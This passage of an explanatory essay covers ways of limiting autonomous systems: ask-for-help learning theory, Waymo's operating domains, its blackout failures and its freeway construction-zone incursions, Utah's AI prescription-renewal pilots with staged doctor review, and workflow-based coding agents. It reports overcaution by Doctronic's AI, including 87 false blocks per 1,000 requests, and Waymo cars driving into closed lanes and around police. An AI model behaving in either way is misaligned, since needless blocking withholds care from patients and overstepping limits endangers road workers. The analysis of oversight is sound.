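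In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate forever or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the agent cannot infer the right action in one from the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks will never have asked about most regions, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

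The outlook improves if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The researchers also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(x,a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any other situation x′, they require

|μ(x,m(x)) − μ(x,m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

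for some constant L. Borrowing the mentor's advice from a nearby situation is then nearly as safe as asking again.

Their algorithm learns to imitate the mentor and proposes an action at each step. It asks whenever the current situation is too far from every one in which the mentor has demonstrated that action, and occasionally at random. Over time, its overall chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where their actions have permanent effects.

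This agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, even if it is confident, so it covers the cases where KnowNo's guarantee no longer holds. But like the similarity counts of Laroche and colleagues, it relies on a measure of how close situations are to each other, and two bowls may look almost identical to a camera even though only one is safe in a microwave.

The agent may also take a very long time to become independent. If n numbers describe a situation, the proven upper limit on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If we ignore constant factors, an agent with n = 1 could ask on 10% of its first million steps. With n = 10, that rises to 72%, and a camera image contains thousands of numbers. These are worst-case limits. A real agent might need far fewer questions, but this is not guaranteed.

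The theory also assumes a mentor who answers every question immediately, but a power cut could leave a whole fleet of robots asking the same few people for help at once.

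## Waymo: driving only where the system is judged fit

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, limits its driverless taxis mainly through their operating envelope. They may drive only on the roads, in the areas and in the weather for which the company and its regulators have judged them fit, and they must be able to stop safely when conditions fall outside those limits. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and the taxis sent questions to Waymo's staff faster than the staff could answer them. The trouble that day came from how the cars stopped. On freeways, from which California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026, the cars entered places they should have stayed out of.

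### Domains and safe stops

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless cars may use the state's public roads. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. These can include the weather, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One car's domain might be the streets of a single city at up to 45 miles per hour, day or night, but not in snow.

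California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to carry the public to define the domain where its cars will drive and, for an ordinary car, to complete at least 50,000 test miles throughout that domain. The company must certify that its cars are designed so they cannot drive themselves anywhere else. It must also list the conditions the cars cannot handle reliably and describe how they respond to those conditions. To add a type of road, a new area or different hours later, it has to apply again, with at least 25,000 test miles. California adopted these rules in April 2026, and a background paper for a California State Assembly (2026) hearing calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018.

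The domain can therefore start small and widen as evidence comes in, but mileage alone is weak evidence. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a serious failure, a regulator can be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. The company also has to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

A car that reaches the edge of its domain falls back to a *minimal risk condition*. California's rules define this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition comes almost word for word from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International. Another standard, ISO 34503, calls for the car either to carry out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition or to hand over to a person who is ready to drive, according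 to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). Waymo's taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so they have to carry out the stop themselves.

In an August 2026 statement of its operating domain, Waymo (2026) says it may restrict driving at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, its driving system should be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which Waymo (2020) also called a "fallback" in its safety report.

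Some of these limits are easy to enforce. A map shows where the car is and what kind of road it is on, so the route-planning software can exclude a street, or every freeway, before the trip begins. Other limits depend on the car perceiving conditions that no map shows, such as sudden fog or cones that a road crew put out an hour ago. The car has to recognise these with the same sensors and software that it uses to drive, and if it does not, the fallback never starts.

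### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Occasionally, a car sends staff a request to confirm its choice before it moves. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

This time nearly a third of the city lost power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city was advising residents to stay at home. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots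 in waves.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that the cars appeared to have stopped in junctions and live traffic lanes, and that some were blocking others.

### Safe for one car, harmful for a fleet

When a single car waits half a minute at a dark traffic signal, the delay does little harm and may improve safety a lot, but the trade-off is different when the whole fleet needs help at once.

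When cars send requests faster than a team of fixed size can answer them, the delays keep growing. In a made-up example, ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, with five requests a minute, a car rarely waits. If a blackout raises the number to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. The requests eventually slow down, because cars that are stuck stop sending them.

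Rules for when a robot should ask a person for help usually treat the burden of a question as fixed. Here, each question made the next one more burdensome. Each stopped car also made further stops more harmful, because drivers can steer around one stopped taxi but not a row of them. Even after a car receives its answer, another taxi waiting in front may block it. Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats every car as independent.

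Smith also speculated about other possible causes. The mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected everything the staff suggested, or the requests might have been poorly sorted and assigned, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. In its account, Waymo confirms the overload but does not say how well it managed the queue.

The blackout also showed how little a car has to do to meet the definition of a minimal risk condition. A car that halts in the middle of a junction is stable and stopped, and it may be less likely to crash than if it drove on. Smith has argued for years that SAE's definition needs a minimum standard. In an earlier piece, Smith wrote that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation that relies on a human driver as its fallback. California's rules partly address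 this by requiring companies to explain how a car will stop safely if its driving system fails, which includes moving a safe distance out of the traffic lanes where practicable.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for police and fire crews.

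With fewer requests for confirmation, Waymo relies more on the cars' own decisions, and the blackout is only partial evidence that this is safe. If all 7,000 crossings went well, the chance of an error per crossing is probably below about 1 in 2,300. But staff had confirmed some of those crossings, and Waymo did not say how many. The figure therefore covers the cars and staff together and may not hold for the cars alone, particularly at junctions where low confidence had led them to request confirmation.

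Information about power cuts also doesn't help in other kinds of emergency, such as an earthquake that blocks streets all over a city. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed staff. Since July 2026, California's rules have included some limits on whole fleets. When an emergency official marks out an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The DMV can also reduce how many cars a company may run in an area. Such a cap seems crude, but it limits how many cars can get stuck there at once.

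### Into closed freeway lanes

On 12 November 2025, Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to some passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). Within a year, its cars had repeatedly driven into stretches of freeway closed for construction.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
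|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | A car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. |
| 19 April | Phoenix | The same thing happened five times. |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. |
| 5 November | Route 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active construction closure. |
| 6 November | Highway 280, San Francisco | A car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. |

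*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, describes two restrictions on freeway driving. Waymo imposed the first in April, until it had taken steps to make its cars more aware of closures, and the second after the May incidents, while it looked for the causes. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger from May who described a car driving through cones, swerving around large trucks and speeding away from the police.

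In June, Waymo recalled the software on all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when the car might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and to let staff give more help to a car that had entered one.

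Every affected car had the new software by 29 June. According to the recall report, cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, and Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) that the service was coming back at the end of July. About three months later, the cars were in another construction closure.

### Why the cars did not stay out

The cars were formally still within their domain, which included freeways, and freeways have roadworks. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, to end the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations "within their operational design domain". The domain was wider than the cars' competence, so a check for whether they had left it would not have stopped them.

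According to Waymo's recall report, some cars entered the zones because they failed to recognise them, and others because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car might have detected the cones but still driven between them because it rated a slow truck ahead as the greater danger. Such a car would have weighed the closure against other considerations instead of treating it as a fixed limit.

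Recognising a danger may not be enough either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a second recall from the same spring, describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not stop. Stopping in fast traffic has its own risks, so a freeway is one of the harder places to design a fallback for. The construction-zone update required a car only to slow down, rather than stop, when it detected that it might be inside a zone, which is probably sensible while the detection is uncertain.

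The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Human drivers misread road signs too, but each makes their own mistakes. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads a layout of cones, the next is likely to misread it too. As in the blackout, adding up the risks of single cars would underestimate the risk from the fleet.

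Planned closures can be mapped, so that the route planner keeps the car out of them and the car does not have to perceive them itself. That would probably have helped in Phoenix, where the zones were planned in advance. Mapping cannot help with unreported closures, or with patrol cars that begin to hold back traffic a minute before the taxi arrives.

### California's order

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November 2026. The order covers the public service and driverless testing on every freeway in the state. Waymo may still carry passengers on other streets.

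The department called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). This legal term means there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the department restricts or stops the driving before it finishes investigating. Many other grounds for restricting a permit require 30 days' written notice, but an imminent hazard allows the department to act at once. The company has five days to request a hearing, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

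To get California's freeway ban lifted, Waymo has to satisfy the DMV with evidence that it has corrected the problems. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, as of 18 November, the DMV had given no date for a return.

Banning every freeway trip keeps the cars out of construction zones there, but it also stops many trips that would have met none. The cars can obey the ban using only a map. A narrower order to avoid only construction zones would have required them to recognise the zones, which they had failed to do.

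### What the restriction costs

The wider ban makes passengers' trips longer. During the first freeway pause, eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* noted that detours could lengthen rides. Before Waymo was allowed on freeways, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained that its cars took longer than an ordinary taxi to cross the city.

Restricting service may also reduce safety, because some passengers will switch to cars with human drivers. According to Potter, Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes than cars with human drivers, counting only the miles its cars drove without a human driver.

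Waymo produced this analysis of its own cars. It is an observational study that compares their crash rate with an estimated rate for human drivers, so the result depends on how well the comparison group is chosen. Human drivers also travel on roads and in weather that Waymo's cars avoid, and a fair comparison has to exclude those miles or adjust for them. Still, Waymo had counted more than 100 million fully autonomous miles by December 2025. Over that distance, a gap of 82% is unlikely to be luck, and it is a good reason to keep the cars on ordinary streets.

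It says little about freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, in some of its cities and at first to some of its passengers, and then paused them for part of 2026. Most of the miles therefore probably come from other roads, and they could hide a poor result on freeways. Suppose that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on every kind of road, and that driverless cars cover 100 million miles with these results:

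| Road | Miles | Crashes expected with human drivers | Crashes of driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95 million | 95 | 12 |
| Freeways | 5 million | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 100 million | 100 | 18 |

Suppose the driverless cars had 82% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but 20% more on freeways. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers on freeways too, but the overall figure can't show whether they are.

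Crash counts also leave out the events that led to the ban. A car that drives past a road crew without touching anyone adds miles to the record but no crash, so it slightly lowers the crash rate.

### The state's case and the company's

Waymo points out that nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incidents and that the cars hit nothing, and it describes them as largely isolated. It extended the pause to other states without waiting for an order, and its street service has continued with more than half a million trips a week.

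The DMV's main argument is that the incidents kept happening. It told KQED for *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The June update was supposed to improve how well the cars recognized construction zones and responded to emergency vehicles in them. After the update, the cars entered another construction zone, and one tried to get around the highway patrol, although the update may not have covered that last situation.

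The state has the stronger case on freeways. The lack of injuries on Route 101 is weak evidence of safety, because even if each of the three incursions had carried a 50% chance of hurting someone, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance that nobody was hurt. The people at risk were road workers, who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car and gained nothing from a quicker trip. Waymo's record better supports letting its cars stay on city streets, which the order allows.

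A more precise judgement would require an error rate, which nobody can calculate from the recall report because it lists incidents but not the number of closures the cars handled correctly. A ban can make such evidence harder to collect, but Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. They can intervene before a car enters a closed lane, and the company can record what the car was about to do.

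To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an error. Those encounters would also have to be at many different sites, because a hundred cars passing the same row of cones with the same software show little about how they would handle other closures.

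## Utah: an AI that may renew prescriptions but not write new ones

In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A patient who is running out of a medicine chats with the system online, and it recommends a renewal if nothing seems wrong. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Doctors check the system's decisions and can step in before a mistake happens. They will check fewer decisions as evidence of the system's competence builds up.

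The law lets only licensed professionals prescribe. But Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic, and in January 2026 they announced the service. The state promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company as long as it followed the contract, and patients kept their right to sue. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot the first of its kind.

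### What the contract allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment, or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people misuse them. All the parties signed the agreement, although it is titled a draft.

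The contract also lists 192 medicines, and the AI may renew nothing else. The list includes blood-pressure tablets, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and vitamins. It leaves out warfarin and lithium, which require regular blood tests. This is the simplest form of action set. Software can check a medicine's name against the list correctly every time, even if the AI has badly misunderstood the patient.

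Each request goes through the same steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the medicine and dose, and checks that the name matches.
3. Doctronic looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
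4. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it still works and whether it has side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

If the software cannot match the patient to the prescription, it stops and offers an email address for technical support. The AI has to refer a case to a doctor when the information conflicts, when the patient may be having trouble with the medicine, or when the case exceeds a preset complexity threshold, which the contract does not specify. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see which renewals came from an AI. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

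The first three steps mostly compare one record with another. The fourth depends on the AI asking the right questions and the patient knowing the answers, so it is much harder to enforce, like Waymo's limits around unmapped roadworks.

### Three stages of review

The contract widens the AI's permission in stages.

| Stage | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
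| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the requirement for moving to stage 2. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move, and the office still has to approve the move. This is an improvement because the contract's class of blood thinners contains only five of the 192 medicines. If patients had asked for every medicine equally often, the first 250 cases would have included only six or seven renewals from that class. The AI could then have renewed blood thinners without prior review, based mostly on its record with other medicines such as allergy tablets. The same problem can recur within a group, because most of the 250 blood thinner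 prescriptions could be for aspirin.

Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with its AI, but its contract sets no minimum rate. A second company, Legion Health, has a stricter contract. Its AI may renew only psychiatric maintenance medicines, such as common antidepressants, and not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the case to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce says doctors must agree with the AI in over 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review in advance, and in over 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

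With 250 cases, "over 98%" allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time by luck, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time. The second gate would almost certainly catch the weaker AI, but only after its patients had received their renewals.

### What 250 cases can show

A sample of 250 renewals is large enough to estimate how often common events happen. If doctors agree with 91% of the renewals, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. A sample this size would also reveal if the system often misread labels or failed to ask about allergies.

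A review of 250 renewals can miss rare harms. If none of the 250 is harmful, the state can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1.2%, or about one in 84. The table gives the chance that at least one harmful renewal turns up during review.

| True rate of harmful renewals | Chance of seeing one in 250 cases | Chance of seeing one in 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | over 99.9% |
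| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

If one renewal in 1,000 were harmful, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would harm about 100 people a year, yet its first 250 cases would probably include no harmful renewals. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the reviewing doctor recognises every harmful renewal. Some harm appears only after weeks or months on the medicine, and the gate is based on the number of cases reviewed rather than on how long patients are followed.

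Sampling in stage 3 finds rare errors slowly. If the AI makes one dangerous renewal a month and doctors review a random 10% of renewals, they will take ten months on average to find one, or twenty months if they review 5%. Complaints from patients and pharmacists may well reach the company sooner.

### The first results

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that Doctronic rated the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed, and put none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses. The office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

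In May 2026 the state published figures for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes in detail. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and called 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, that would give:

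| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI refers to a doctor | 87 | 193 |

In the 65 disputed renewals, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

The AI appears to have some skill at picking out the harder cases. A program that recommended every renewal would have matched the doctors in 742 of the 1,000 cases, or 74%. Doctronic's AI referred 280 patients, and 91% of the renewals it did recommend were acceptable, but 87 of the referrals were false blocks.

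Whether 91% is good enough to do without the doctors depends on the medicine. About ten renewals are undisputed for every one that is disputed, so by Heiner's reliability condition the AI is worth using only if a wrong renewal does less than ten times as much harm as a right one does good. This is plausible for vitamin D but doubtful for a blood thinner.

The state's AI office said it was in no hurry to reduce the false blocks. It called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, though it said that reducing it would eventually improve access to care. A false block does fairly little harm here, since the patient only has to deal with a doctor. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

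If the system were tuned to approve more renewals, it would no longer be the one the doctors checked, yet the contract does not restart the count of 250 after an update. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget quotes, warns of a similar "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted product without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in early July doctors were still reviewing every renewal and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

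### What agreement with doctors measures

Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher agreement rate of 97%. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can only raise the rate, because second doctors didn't review the renewals that first doctors had approved. First doctors approved 910 of every 1,000 recommended renewals, and second doctors approved about 60 of the other 90. If second doctors had also reviewed the 910 and questioned 5% of them, about 45 more renewals would have been in dispute.

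Still, the second reviews show that doctors often disagree about what they need to know before renewing a prescription, so no AI could agree with all of them. Neither 91% nor 97% would pass Legion's gate, though the comparison is rough because the two companies may count requests for more information differently.

A larger weakness is that the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asks about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the doctor reading the transcript may not think of them either, and both may approve a dangerous renewal. A doctor could check for this by interviewing some of the patients afresh and deciding without seeing the AI's answer. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review, which should help with that, but outside reviewers may still miss the same symptoms if they read the same transcripts.

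Before these results came out, the state had quoted a much better figure of over 99% agreement between Doctronic's AI and doctors. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that figure and critics' objection that the finding was not peer-reviewed. It probably comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits that Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of those visits, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Choosing a treatment for a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart medicine, so the AI's record in urgent care is weak evidence of its competence at renewing prescriptions.

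### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after the service had opened. In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, checking for side effects, new interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this reassessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported their call.

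The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. Officials said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and offered to review the results with the board. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

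The reply defends stage 1 well, but the board was worried about renewals without a doctor's reassessment, which stage 1 is meant to prepare for. The American College of Physicians stated the objection more precisely in June, when it opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. It added that a refill request can be an important chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

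### When the patient has changed

Renewing a prescription can be riskier than it sounds. A doctor has already chosen the medicine and the patient has already taken it, but the patient may since have become pregnant, started another medicine or lost some kidney function. Any of these changes could make the same medicine at the same dose the wrong treatment.

The risk also grows with repeated renewals. Suppose that each month 1% of patients develop a condition that makes their medicine unsuitable. Three months after their last examination, about 3% would have such a condition, and after a year about 11%. The AI's questions will catch some of these changes, but a patient can't report a rise in potassium that nobody has measured.

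Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy has dispensed. A full health record can also contain blood tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay, and this led to a dispute over whether Doctronic should have to obtain one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum*, dated 6 May 2026, compared three options.

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
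|---|---|
| A | Renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record, or if the patient accepts a free video appointment |
| B | Recommend one or the other, and record the reason if the patient declines both |
| C | Nothing new |

The office recommended B, noting that human prescribers often lack the full record too. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue without much individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking a doctor. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might shut out the people with the most to gain. The memo also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to failure to take medicines as prescribed, though only some of those patients stopped because they couldn't get a renewal.

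The memo acknowledges the weak point of this comparison. An emergency doctor without a record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. And Doctronic's AI handles long-term illness, where past measurements matter most.

One of the memo's arguments for B is less convincing. It says that a mandatory record would add little safety because the list already leaves out the medicines for which a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin and five statins, for which the memo itself mentions kidney and liver tests respectively, and the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which it proposes a mandatory blood test.

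The memo's proposals for particular medicines deal with the problem more directly.

| Medicine | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for heart rhythm | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill, and refer any "yes" to a doctor. Require current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review every six months after that |
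| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew short courses automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

All but the first of these rules limit how long the AI can keep renewing a prescription before somebody examines or tests the patient. Limiting the age of the evidence as well as the medicine seems right because the risk grows with time. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list. Its published summary of changes to the contract does not include a rule on health records.

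A renewal is therefore low-risk when the patient's health is stable and the medicine has a wide margin for error. The list of medicines can ensure only that margin. The AI relies on what patients tell it to judge whether their health is stable, so requiring examinations at fixed intervals would probably help more than asking more questions.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that lets an AI write initial prescriptions. Nolla Health will use it to treat acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The launch also included a pilot for physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

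Nolla's AI has to diagnose the patient, which Doctronic's does not, and a wrong diagnosis would start the patient on the wrong treatment. To limit that risk, the state lets the AI prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe tablets. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

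Whether a prescription is new or a renewal is a poor guide to its risk. A mistaken first prescription for a cream that irritates the skin does less damage than a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner, and the patient can usually undo the mistake by stopping the cream. Utah's AI office says it is more reluctant to test a use of AI when mistakes would be more damaging or harder to reverse.

Nolla's stages also improve on Doctronic's. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. If the state also records how often the two doctors disagree, it can compare the AI's agreement rate with theirs. To reach stage 2, where doctors review prescriptions weekly after the fact, the AI needs an agreement rate of at least 95% and no missed mandatory blocks over hundreds of cases. In stage 3, doctors check at least 10% of cases each month and every reported injury. A severe injury or critical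 failure returns the whole service to full review, whereas Doctronic's contract leaves that decision to the state.

"No missed blocks" is a less strict standard than it sounds. If 300 patients use the service and one in 20 is pregnant, under age or otherwise excluded, the AI has only 15 chances to miss one. Catching all 15 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18%. Testers can get a much better estimate by submitting hundreds of invented patients who should all be refused, and the state says outside auditors will stress-test the safeguards.

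### Which reviews count

On 24 November 2026, the AI office published a draft law that would write some of this into statute. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) says the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician judging the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count. By that definition, only stage 1 of the Utah pilots involves meaningful review. The draft would let an AI work as in stages 2 and 3 only under a temporary contract with the state.

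The definition also excludes review by a clinician who has too many cases, or too little time or information, to judge each one. This may be the hardest requirement to meet as the pilots grow. If a doctor needs two minutes to check a renewal, 100,000 renewals a year take more than 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. If a company employed only one doctor to sign them all, that doctor could properly check only about half.

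## Fixed procedures for language models: software repair and a small shop

In Utah, every request to renew a prescription goes through the same steps in the same order. Developers building on a language model can use that design or a freer one. In a *workflow*, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps, and the program calls the model only to do the work within each step. In an *agent*, the model gets a goal and some tools and chooses each next step. Willison's *Building effective agents* credits this distinction to Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

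A workflow is a fully fixed routine because the model cannot skip or reorder steps that the program controls, although it can still do any of them badly.

### How Agentless repairs a program

In 2024, most research on automatic software repair was about agents. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether agents were worth their complexity, and built a workflow to find out. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problem reports, or issues, from public Python projects. A system has to change the project's code so that the problem goes away. Agentless handles every issue like this:

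1. The model reads the issue and a list of the project's file names, and picks out suspicious files. A search for code that resembles the issue adds more, and the program keeps three.
2. The model sees only the headings of the functions and classes in those files, and chooses the ones worth a closer look.
3. It reads those in full and names the places to edit. The program asks for this four times, since the answers vary.
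4. For each of the four answers, the model writes ten short patches, which makes 40.
5. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the fault. The program runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that fail to show the fault, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. The program runs the project's existing tests and the new test on all 40 patches, drops the ones that do worse, and submits the patch that occurs most often among the survivors.

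Using the model GPT-4o, Agentless fixed more issues than any open-source agent.

| System (all with GPT-4o) | Issues fixed, of 300 | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 96 (32.0%) | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | 92 (30.7%) | not given |
| Moatless | 74 (24.7%) | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | 55 (18.3%) | $2.53 |

Agentless's lead of four issues over AutoCodeRover-v2 could easily be luck, but its lead over SWE-agent is too large for that. Several commercial agents scored higher, up to 43%, though their makers had not released the code. Agentless chose from 40 patches, so some of its success may come from the number of attempts rather than the fixed order of steps.

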